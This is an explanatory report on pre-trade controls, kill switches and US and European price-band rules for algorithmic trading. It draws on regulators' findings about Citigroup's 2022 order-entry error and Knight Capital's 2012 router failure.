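The main US requirement is Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, including those that let clients trade through their connection. The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires them to have controls reasonably designed to reject:

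- orders that would take a client or the firm over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders outside appropriate price or size limits, either singly or "over a short period of time"
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks, even when the orders come from a client's program. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. According to SEC staff, the pre-trade checks must be automatic if any electronic system helps carry out the trade. The rule does not apply to futures, so it would not have covered the E-Mini sale.

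The EU's equivalent is RTS 6, a technical standard for algorithmic traders that also has a UK version. Article 15 is more specific than the US rule. It requires price collars that apply both to each order and over a period of time, maximum order values and volumes, and message limits. It also requires a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns the strategy back on. Firms must count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it.

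Article 15 also allows a firm to override a control that has blocked an order, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override, and a designated person must authorise it.

Neither rule specifies the limits. SEC staff expect a broker to be able to explain why it chose a particular credit or capital threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure.

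European regulators have recently focused on how firms apply these rules. In 2024, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in response to a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had the controls, but their practices varied and were "not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). ESMA published its briefing in February 2026. The briefing is not binding and is still based on the checks in Article 15, but in it ESMA explains how it expects firms to set, test and review them. ESMA also tells firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they design their controls.

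In the UK, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) assessed a sample of trading firms against RTS 6. According to Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, the review found weaknesses including out-of-date documents, inconsistent testing records and uncertainty about who was responsible for which control.

### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

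The Nordic flash crash happened on 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, when a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer made a mistake entering an order. Two regulators investigated the firm and published their findings in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms.

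The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The tool that could have built the list of shares was unavailable, so at 8:54 a.m. the trader used the order management system directly and typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box. The system created an order for 58 million units of a European share index, each worth about $7,700. The order totaled $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

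The trader checked the size of the order, but in a field that showed the wrong number. A data feed had failed, and the system had replaced the missing index price with −1. The system multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up window appeared with 711 warnings, 65 about hard blocks and the rest about soft ones. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss all the soft warnings without reading further. A warning about the value of the whole basket, which was over its $100 million soft limit, was at the bottom of the list. Because of the failed feed, it gave no figure and instead read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found."

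The trader chose to override the soft warnings. The hard blocks removed 58 of the 349 orders, and a final window showed that the remaining 291 were worth about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". The FCA gives these figures for what happened to the basket:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped orders at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
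| The trading system rejected orders on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system started orders, then suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold shares | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The trading algorithm sold less than 1% of what it received, partly because it was designed to spread its sales over the whole day. Spreading the sales gave people time to step in, but it also meant that exchanges received only small slices and could not see the size of the full order.

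The first orders started at 8:56:40. Within six seconds, the trading system had produced 284 alerts, one for each order, because every order was worth more than $25 million. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass them on. Its staff were calling colleagues and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later.

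The trader discovered the error at 9:07 while checking a different system, which showed that the firm had sold far more European shares than expected. It took several attempts to cancel the basket, which stopped at 9:10:30. The total delay was 13 minutes and 50 seconds, and more than ten minutes of that passed before anyone noticed the error, although the computers had flagged the orders almost at once.

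Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The regulators say only that the sales "coincided" with the fall, but the sales probably caused much of it, given the timing and the thin holiday trading. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

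### How tight should a limit be?

Citigroup's hard limit in London was $2 billion for each stock in a basket, so a basket of 349 stocks could have reached nearly $700 billion without triggering it. The New York desk had a $4 billion hard block on the whole basket, but Citigroup had never introduced it in London. The FCA concluded that this block would have prevented the incident. Even a loose limit can stop an enormous error if it applies to the right total, and $4 billion was almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell. The block would not have stopped a smaller mistake, such as an extra zero that turned $58 million into $580 million.

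A limit tight enough to catch an extra zero typed into an order would also interrupt some legitimate trades. Suppose a desk enters 1,000 orders a day and makes one serious typing error a year. If 5% of ordinary orders trigger a warning, staff will see about 12,500 false warnings for each real one, and they will learn to click through them. If only 0.1% do, staff will see about 250 false warnings and are more likely to read them, but an error will have to be larger to trigger one.

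Citigroup had evidence of this problem before 2022. In November 2020, one of its traders dismissed a pop-up about a real fault, and later explained that traders often received it because of problems with data and price limits. According to the PRA, internal reviewers also found that year that managers of a related business were not monitoring how often traders overrode soft blocks. Monitoring overrides can show which warnings have become routine, so the firm can change the limit or question the traders.

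Hard blocks can also lead to mistakes, because people then have to deal with the blocked orders. In May 2018, Citigroup was moving a client's shares by buying and selling the same number at the closing price. An exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, with no price limit. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

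Firms can avoid constantly adjusting order limits by setting them relative to normal trading. A $50 million order may be routine in a large company's shares but more than a day's trading in a small one's. Citigroup had a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but it did not apply to orders sent through the trading algorithms. The FCA found that the block would have stopped every order in the basket. Citigroup extended it to algorithmic orders within two weeks and added a $4 billion limit for whole baskets. It also cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

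Limits on price movements are harder to set because normal movements change. Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised this limit from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets more volatile. The change was reasonable, but nobody reviewed the setting for more than two years. On 2 May 2022, the control suspended only eight orders. The PRA concluded that Citigroup would have sold significantly less with the limit at 5%. If the 15% setting had had an expiry date, staff would have had to decide whether the firm still needed it.

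Firms also have to control who can change a limit and check that it still works. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum order value in a system that quoted prices to clients, without knowing that they needed approval. In January 2021, the firm switched off some checks that it considered redundant, and a software bug also disabled its duplicate-order check. Nobody noticed for four months, because a disabled check produces no alerts. In May, an algorithm began sending about 600 orders a second for one stock. The exchange spotted the problem at 2:27 p.m. Citigroup's staff cancelled the parent order by hand at 2:45, after the system had generated more than a million child orders.

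## Shutting down a faulty algorithm by hand

When a faulty program gets past the pre-trade controls, someone at the firm has to stop it. By then it has already traded, so stopping it limits the damage but doesn't undo it. In 2012, staff at the US broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty order system, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

### From the alarm to the leftover position

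A shutdown usually starts with an alert from monitoring software, an exchange or a colleague who has noticed an odd position. Someone has to work out whether the program is faulty or the market is just moving. A person with the authority to stop the program then uses the kill switch to cancel its unfilled orders and block new ones. Afterwards, the firm must deal with anything the program bought or sold by mistake.

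Take the faulty program from the earlier example, which sells 2,000 shares a second for a fund that wanted to sell only 4,000 in total. The fund's response might go like this:

| Step | Time taken | Shares sold by the end of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 5 seconds | 10,000 |
| Diagnosis | 60 seconds | 130,000 |
| Finding someone with authority | 30 seconds | 190,000 |
| Kill switch | 1 second | 192,000 |
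| Dealing with the position | Hours or days | 192,000 |

The program sells 180,000 of the 192,000 shares while people diagnose the fault and look for a manager. If the supervisor could press the switch before investigating, and took ten seconds to react to the alert, the program would sell only 32,000 shares.

### What a kill switch does and doesn't do

A kill switch can cover a whole firm, one client or a single program. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from the main trade association for futures markets, says firms should build switches that can target individual trading systems where possible. A switch for a single program leaves the others running, but staff must first know which program is at fault. They can use a firm-wide switch without knowing this, but it stops everything.

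Neither kind of switch reverses completed trades. In the example, the fund has sold 188,000 shares too many and must buy them back even if the switch works perfectly. Buying quickly could push the price up, and if the fund pays an average of $1 a share more than it received, it loses $188,000. Buying slowly puts less pressure on the price but gives it more time to rise for other reasons. The switch also doesn't recover the losses of other investors who sold while the price was low.

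The firm may need to trade to repair the damage, which is difficult if it has blocked all its orders. FIA notes that some kill switches therefore still accept orders that reduce the firm's risk.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012. Its order router, SMARS, received parent orders from other Knight systems and sent child orders to exchanges and other venues. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

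The trouble started with a software upgrade. The NYSE was about to launch a program for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. Eligible orders would carry a flag, a yes-or-no marker that made the router use the new code. Knight reused an old flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.

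Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, if Power Peg was activated, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July 2012, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, leaving Power Peg on it. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

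The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, after some customers had sent orders for pre-market trading. One of Knight's systems began sending a group of staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", and it sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

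At the market open, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an internal account called the 33 Account. The account held trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an unfilled order, along with positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new shares were coming from. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, and it didn't display limits, so staff had to know already that the account's limit was $2 million. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate.

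Knight had no procedure for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology team, who tried to repair the router while it was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg, so flagged orders activated it there too. Removing the latest change is a reasonable first response to a software fault, but customers' orders were still arriving. If the team had disconnected the router first, their mistake would not have sent more orders to the market.

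| Result of the fault | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customer orders that Power Peg processed | 212 |
| Trades | More than 4 million, in 154 stocks |
| Shares traded | More than 397 million |
| Unwanted purchases still held | About $3.5 billion, in 80 stocks |
| Shares sold that Knight did not own | About $3.15 billion, in 74 stocks |
| Loss | More than $460 million |

Knight's trades made up over 20% of the volume in 75 of the stocks and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, they made up over half the volume, and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. The exchanges let most of the trades stand, so Knight had to close its positions at a loss.

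In October 2011, one of Knight's desks had accidentally used test data to produce live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's case over the 2012 failure, the first brought under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### What each minute cost

If Knight lost money at a steady rate, each minute cost about $10.2 million:

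$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

The loss probably wasn't steady. If each trade pushed prices further from their normal level, later trades cost more than earlier ones. In the simplest version of this, prices move in proportion to the number of shares traded so far, and the total loss grows with the square of the time:

loss after *t* minutes = $460 million × (*t* ÷ 45)²

| Knight stops the router after | Loss at a steady rate | Saving | Loss if later trades cost more | Saving |
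|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million | $0.2 million | $460 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million | $6 million | $454 million |
| 10 minutes | $102 million | $358 million | $23 million | $437 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | None | $460 million | None |

The true figures probably lie between the two estimates. Paying the spread costs about the same on every trade, which supports the steady estimate, but the failed repair set off Power Peg on more servers partway through, which supports the other. Under either estimate, stopping after ten minutes would have saved more than three-quarters of the money. Knight would have saved all of it if someone had acted on the emails before the market opened.

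### Why people take so long

Senior staff at Knight were watching when the fault began, so inattention did not cause the delay. They could see that something was wrong but could not tell what it was. Staff who receive an alert often face the same problem, because a large position might come from a faulty program, a large client, a late trade report or a real change in the market.

People also hesitate to switch off a program because, if it turns out to be healthy, they have to explain the lost revenue and unfilled customer orders. Waiting another minute usually costs nothing, because most alarms are false. Waiting may therefore seem sensible each time, even though one long wait can cost more than all the unnecessary stops combined. A program that normally makes money is especially hard to stop, because a sudden profit or an unusual burst of trading can look like success.

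It may also be unclear who is allowed to decide. Engineers who understand the software may lack the authority to cut off customers, while senior traders with that authority may be waiting for the engineers to explain the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. For example, a firm could tell its staff to disconnect any router that sends more shares to the market than customers have ordered. Staff could follow that instruction without first finding the missed server.

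Staff who have never practised a shutdown may lose time looking for phone numbers and passwords, or discover that the kill switch does not cover every system. Even cancelling an order can take several attempts, as it did at Citigroup in 2022.

The problem is even harder for a bank that guarantees its clients' trades. *Frenemies at the gates* (Jackson, 2026), a speech on the PRA's concerns about high-speed trading firms, describes how banks gather reports from several venues to calculate a client's total exposure. This takes seconds, or tens of seconds when markets are busy, and it can be minutes before a person acts. When other brokers pass trades to the bank only at the end of the day, the delay can be hours.

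If the client sends its orders through the bank's systems, the bank can shut them off instantly. But many of these clients also connect directly to exchanges. To stop those orders, the bank has to telephone the client and may have to operate separate kill switches at several venues, while remaining responsible for settling every new trade. Jackson compared this to a flood from an upstairs neighbour's pipes, which you can stop only if the neighbour is home. She considered a runaway client program unlikely but potentially very damaging, and asked whether banks had a plan for one and had practised it.

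### Rules for monitoring and kill switches

EU law requires algorithmic trading firms to have a kill switch. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows firms with several trading systems to combine switches and procedures instead of using a single button, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any chosen group of them. A firm with separate systems for shares and futures would not meet this condition if a manager had to persuade two departments to act.

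RTS 6 also requires the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team to monitor its activity in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. On average, Knight made about 7,400 trades and lost roughly $850,000 every five seconds. Firms must respond to an alert "as soon as possible", with no fixed time limit. The Citigroup error showed that the response can be slow even when the alert is prompt.

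RTS 6 also addresses the problems of authority and rehearsal. Compliance staff must always be in contact with someone who can use the kill switch. Regulators and exchanges must always be able to reach the people monitoring the algorithms, and firms must test their contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours. Firms also need a written policy on using the switch and a plan for managing the orders and positions left behind. They must test these arrangements every year and be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

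The PRA (2018) expects the banks and large investment firms it supervises to have both manual and automatic kill switches, and to require a person to restart trading. Firms should write down what happens to waiting orders, who can authorise a restart and what staff should consider before stopping or restarting. They should also test how quickly the procedure works, because testing only whether the switch works could miss the much longer delay before anyone uses it.

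Exchanges have switches too. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the equivalent standard for trading venues, an exchange must be able to cancel a member's waiting orders in three situations:

- the member asks because it is technically unable to cancel them itself
- the order book contains erroneous duplicate orders
- the exchange or a regulator has suspended the member.

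The exchange must also be able to suspend a member at the request of the firm that clears its trades. This lets clearing firms cut off a client they can't reach, although they may have to ask several exchanges. In the US, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) lists kill switches among the tools that futures exchanges and traders have developed to control the risks of electronic trading.

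A related exchange service, cancel-on-disconnect, removes a firm's waiting orders if its connection fails. During a major network failure at the firm, it may be the only mechanical way to remove them. FIA still recommends making it optional, because cancelling orders can add to a firm's risk. If a firm has just bought shares and has an order waiting to sell them, losing that order leaves it holding the shares. FIA also says that a client should not be able to override an exchange's kill switch when its broker has used it against them.

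### What supervisors have found

The FCA's 2025 review of algorithmic trading controls covered ten firms that trade with their own money. It found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls and that their self-assessments had generally improved since a similar review in 2018. However, some firms' lists of algorithms did not show who was allowed to operate each one. Compliance staff at some firms understood the controls poorly, which limited their ability to challenge traders. Some firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers also had a poor understanding of how the suppliers had developed them.

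These weaknesses would slow a shutdown. Someone who sees an alert needs to know who runs the algorithm, and an independent risk or compliance team can do little in an emergency if it has to rely on the trader to explain what is happening. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, shows that the regulator required formal assurances of progress from two of the ten firms.

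The review is weaker evidence of how firms would perform in an emergency. The FCA examined documents and data and met with firms, but it did not report how long any of them took to stop a live algorithm. Knight had reviewed its controls before 2012 and concluded that they met the SEC's rule, but its reviewers mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

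ESMA's February 2026 briefing is more specific about who should be watching. It does not count the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders. It also does not consider an IT department a suitable second line of defence, because the department lacks the powers and procedures to challenge a trader. By that standard, Knight was wrong to rely on its technology team even before the team removed the wrong code.

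ESMA also wants firms to decide in advance how to respond to different alerts. They could stop an algorithm for one stock, market or client before using the full kill switch. A firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after changing its kill-switch logic or alert thresholds, because a change meant to make it safer can introduce a new fault.

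### Automatic or manual?

An automatic stop could have saved Knight most of its loss even with a very loose limit. Its unwanted positions totalled about $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales, and grew by an average of $148 million a minute. At that pace, the 33 Account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. A limit that low might have interrupted normal business, but a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds. If losses also grew at a steady rate, Knight would have lost roughly $7 million by then. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but it had nothing similar on the router.

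False alarms are the main cost of stopping an algorithm automatically. Suppose a false stop costs a firm $50,000 in missed trades, while a real fault costs $1 million a minute. An automatic stop that acts five minutes sooner than a person would save $5 million, enough to pay for 100 false stops. This favours automatic stops for programs that can lose money quickly. For a slow execution algorithm that loses $1,000 a minute, acting five minutes sooner would save only $5,000, so a person can reasonably take the time to check.

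FIA is more cautious, describing the kill switch as a last resort that depends on human judgement. It argues that the switch may be redundant if traders, brokers and exchanges all have adequate pre-trade controls. Knight's failure is consistent with this argument, because its router's controls were inadequate. But Knight had believed they were adequate, and a kill switch is useful when a firm is wrong about its other controls.

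Stopping a program halfway through a trade can also create a new risk. Suppose an arbitrage program is buying $10 million of futures and selling $10 million of shares, so that a fall in the market would cost the firm little. If a kill switch stops the program after it has bought all the futures but sold only $4 million of shares, the firm has $6 million of unhedged futures, and a 2% fall would cost it $120,000. A switch that still allowed risk-reducing orders would let the firm sell the extra futures. But if the switch checked each market separately, it would also let the firm buy back the $4 million of shares, because that closes a position. This would leave all $10 million of futures unhedged.

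The wider danger is that many firms stop at once. If six of ten equally active market makers switch off automatically after a 3% fall, 60% of the group's buy orders disappear when sellers need them. The next sale pushes the price down further and may trigger the other four firms' limits. Firms' own safety controls had a similar effect on 6 May 2010. Requiring a person to restart trading keeps buyers out of the market for longer.

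The risk that many firms will stop trading at once depends largely on what triggers the stop. A fall in the market affects every firm, so stops based on market prices are likely to go off together. A mismatch between a parent order and the child orders sent to fill it is usually a problem at one firm alone, and it is much clearer evidence of a fault. An automatic stop therefore suits a program that has traded more than its owner ordered, as Knight's router did. When the only warning is a sharp price move, a firm could automatically reduce the size of its orders while a person decides whether to withdraw.

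## Setting price limits for a single stock

A trading firm can switch off only its own faulty program, so limiting the damage from all programs at once requires a rule that applies no matter who sent the orders. For individual US stocks, that rule is Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), a system of price bands and short trading pauses that covers every US trading venue.

After the crash of 6 May 2010, US exchanges introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks that only paused trading. In April 2011 the exchanges proposed replacing them with Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which first blocks trades outside a range around the recent price and can then pause trading. LULD began as a trial on 8 April 2013, and the SEC made it permanent in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019).

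Blocking trades outside a price band removes part of the intervention delay. With a lower band at $23.75, nobody can sell at $23.74 in ordinary trading, however fast the price is dropping. The total fall then depends only on where the band is, not on how quickly the exchange can act.

### How the bands follow the price

The bands lie a fixed percentage above and below a reference price:

price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

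The reference price is the arithmetic mean of the stock's eligible trades over the previous five minutes. A trade of 100 shares counts as much as a trade of 10,000. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's stock with a reference price of $25 and bands 5% below and above it, at $23.75 and $26.25.

The percentage depends on the stock's tier and its previous closing price. Tier 1 contains the stocks in two indices of large companies, the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, along with heavily traded ETFs and similar products. Tier 2 contains almost everything else.

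| Previous close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

Cheap stocks need wider bands because a move of a few cents is a large percentage of their price. But because the cut-offs are fixed, a Tier 1 stock that closed at $3.00 can move about 60 cents from its reference price the next day, while one that closed at $3.01 can move only about 15 cents.

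Leveraged ETFs, which multiply the daily movement of an index, have proportionally wider bands. A fund that triples the daily movement has a band of 30% instead of 10%. The percentages also double in the last 25 minutes of the day for all Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks priced at $3 or less.

The two data processors that run the public feed recalculate the five-minute mean continuously, but they update the reference price only when the new mean differs from it by at least 1%. Each new reference price then stays in effect for at least 30 seconds. The bands for the $25 stock therefore stay in place if the mean falls to $24.80, but move to $23.51 and $25.99 if it falls to $24.75.

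The bands also used to be twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of trading, when prices are least settled. When they narrowed at 9:45 a.m., some firms had not yet moved their quotes inside the new limits. According to figures from the exchanges, more than 21% of all limit states and trading pauses occurred in the next five minutes. In 2019 the SEC agreed to remove the wider opening bands, partly because the change in width was causing unnecessary pauses.

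### From a limit state to a pause

If the $25 stock falls until the lowest offer on any exchange is $23.75, the lower band, it enters a limit state that can last up to 15 seconds. Traders can still buy at $23.75, but exchanges must not display cheaper offers. Bids below the band stay visible but are marked to show that nobody can trade against them. The full rules are in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026).

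Suppose sellers are offering 2,000 shares at the lower band. If buyers take 1,500 within 15 seconds and the sellers cancel the other 500, the limit state ends, and the processors calculate new bands from the latest five-minute mean. If the other 500 are still on offer after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute trading pause. During the pause, traders can display bids and offers on any exchange but cannot trade. The listing exchange then tries to restart trading with an auction. The same steps apply when the highest bid is at the upper band, with the roles of buyers and sellers swapped.

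The two waiting periods help different traders. Fifteen seconds is long enough for a market maker's program to detect a cheap offer and buy it. A person needs more time to find out why the price fell, and five minutes may be enough to read a company announcement or call a broker.

A stock can also get stuck without entering a limit state. If the best bid is $23.50, below the lower band, and the best offer is $26.00, inside the bands, nobody can trade against the bid and the stock is in a straddle state. This doesn't trigger an automatic pause, but the listing exchange can declare one if trading looks abnormal. Most straddle states just reflect a wide gap between buyers' and sellers' prices.

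### Which falls escape

Because the bands follow the price, a stock can fall a long way without reaching them. The published rules don't specify the slowest fall that triggers a limit state, so the figures below are estimates calculated for this report from the formula. They assume that the price is steady at first and then falls by the same percentage every minute, with trades evenly spaced.

In a steady fall, the mean of the last five minutes is roughly the price at the middle of that period, 2.5 minutes ago. To reach a 5% band, the price must therefore fall by about 5% in 2.5 minutes:

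5% ÷ 2.5 minutes = 2% a minute

A stock that falls by 1% a minute never reaches a lower band set 5% below its five-minute mean price. After ten minutes, a $25 stock is trading at $22.61, almost 10% below where it started. The five-minute mean is about $23.19, so the lower band is at $22.03. The price has passed the original lower band of $23.75, but the band had moved down before the price reached that level.

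The update rule makes the system slightly more sensitive. The processors ignore changes of less than 1%, so the reference price can be almost 1% higher than the latest mean. This keeps the lower band closer to the falling price and reduces the minimum speed to about 1.6% a minute. In the example, the rule could raise the band to at most $22.25, which is still below the price.

| Fall per minute | When the price reaches the 5% band | Total fall |
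|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never | 9.6% after ten minutes |
| 1.5% | Never | 14% after ten minutes |
| 2% | After 3 minutes and 2 seconds | 6% |
| 5% | After 1 minute | 5% |
| 10% | After 29 seconds | 5% |

The slower falls in the table cause larger losses than the faster ones because nothing interrupts them. Smaller companies' stocks can fall even faster without interruption. With a 10% band, a steady fall has to be faster than about 3.4% a minute to trigger a limit state, so a Tier 2 stock falling 3% a minute could lose 26% in ten minutes without triggering one. The same is true of a Tier 1 stock in the last 25 minutes of the day.

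Trades are rarely so evenly spaced in a real crash. On 6 May 2010, the number of E-Mini contracts traded each minute almost quadrupled as the price fell. When trading speeds up, recent prices carry more weight in the mean, so the bands follow the price more closely. If the number of trades doubled every minute, the mean would be only about 1.3 minutes behind the price. Even without the update rule's small effect, the stock would then have to fall by about 3.7% a minute to reach a 5% band.

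Price bands based on the mean of recent trade prices are especially weak against faulty algorithms. A program that sends thousands of small sell orders adds thousands of low prices to the mean, so its own trades help push the lower band down. If there is little trading near the low, the older, higher prices dominate the mean, and the stock reaches the band sooner.

LULD's designers were targeting sudden moves, and there is a reasonable case for leaving slower ones alone. A stock may fall by 10% in ten minutes because investors are absorbing bad news, and people have more time to respond than in a crash lasting seconds. But ten minutes is not always enough. Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop its router, and the trader at Citigroup took more than ten minutes to notice the mistaken order in 2022. European shares fell by about 4% in the first five minutes of that episode, or less than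 1% a minute. A US stock falling steadily at that pace would not have reached a 5% band. In such cases, the firm's own limits on its total trading are a better defence.

### Jumps that end within seconds

Very fast moves pose a different problem. The reference price hardly changes during the move, so the size of the move determines whether it reaches the band. With a 5% band, a stock can drop 4% in one second without reaching the limit, while an 8% drop would be stopped at 5%.

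The price jumps that Henrichs and colleagues studied could be as small as 0.8%. For the $25 stock, that is 20 cents, less than a sixth of the distance to the band. In the earlier example of a thin order book, even the 4% fall from $50 to $48 would have ended 50 cents above the lower band.

Most of these jumps were over almost immediately. When the researchers raised the time limit from 1.5 to two seconds, they found less than 12% more jumps. A limit state can last for 15 seconds, so a jump that reaches the band may trigger a limit state and reverse before a pause is due. The band can still protect investors by preventing trades at even worse prices.

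The bands also miss some jumps because LULD's daytime bands apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m. Henrichs and colleagues found that jumps were most common just after the market opened and after regular trading ended. If a stock plunges at 4:05 p.m., perhaps after the company reports its results, no LULD band limits the fall.

Jumps also tended to cluster, with several on one day and more over the following days. A series of small drops can add up to a large fall without any of them reaching a band, as long as the mean has time to adjust between drops.

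Catching most of these jumps would take much narrower bands. With a 0.8% band, the $25 stock would enter a limit state whenever its best offer fell to $24.80. Even bands of 5% and 10% produce hundreds of limit states a day.

### How often stocks reached the bands in 2025

The exchanges publish yearly counts through the LULD Operating Committee, which runs the system:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
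| Limit states | 75,217 | 97,195 | +29.2% |
| Trading pauses | 8,787 | 10,763 | +22.5% |
| Pauses as a share of limit states | 11.7% | 11.1% | −0.6 points |
| Straddle states | 882,426 | 1,038,459 | +17.7% |

Trading pauses averaged about 43 a day in 2025, across more than 10,000 stocks and funds. Roughly eight out of nine limit states ended without a pause.

Most of the pauses involved smaller companies. Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more made up 41% of the securities but accounted for about 65% of the pauses. The thousand or so company shares in Tier 1 together averaged less than one pause a day. Pauses were also concentrated at the start of the day. About 17% came in the first 15 minutes, which make up less than 4% of regular trading hours.

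The committee concluded that the results did not suggest the bands needed recalibrating. The share of limit states that became pauses was stable, which is consistent with that view, since a sudden change might have meant that the bands no longer suited the market. But the counts are weak evidence that the current percentages are right.

Records of limit states and pauses include only stocks that reached a band, so they omit falls too slow to reach one. They also don't show whether a pause stopped a faulty program or delayed a justified price change. The many limit states that ended without a pause are ambiguous too. The band may have prevented bad trades until buyers arrived, or one seller may have briefly offered shares at the band and then cancelled, with no danger to anyone.

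The increase since 2024 is also hard to interpret, because more volatile trading would produce more limit states even if the bands worked as before. The committee's measure of volatility rose by between 17% and 22% for large companies and for all types of exchange-traded fund. For smaller companies, where most pauses occur, the average fell by 1% while the median rose by 11%. The number of leveraged funds grew by 46%, but they had very few pauses, so they cannot explain much of the increase.

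The exchanges are judging a system they designed and run. Each exchange has a vote on the operating committee, as does FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers. Brokers and investors can only advise. When the SEC made LULD permanent, one group that wrote in support argued that fund managers and brokers should join the committee. The SEC considered the request outside the scope of its decision.

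Comparing stocks that barely reached a price band with similar stocks that narrowly missed one would give better evidence. A count of the large, short-lived falls that never triggered a limit state would also help.

### European collars and auctions

European exchanges typically combine two limits. A dynamic collar surrounds a recent price, usually that of the last trade. A static collar surrounds an older price, often that of the last auction, so it can catch a slow fall. If the next trade would be outside either collar, the exchange stops continuous trading and holds a short auction. These exchanges usually have no equivalent of the 15-second limit state.

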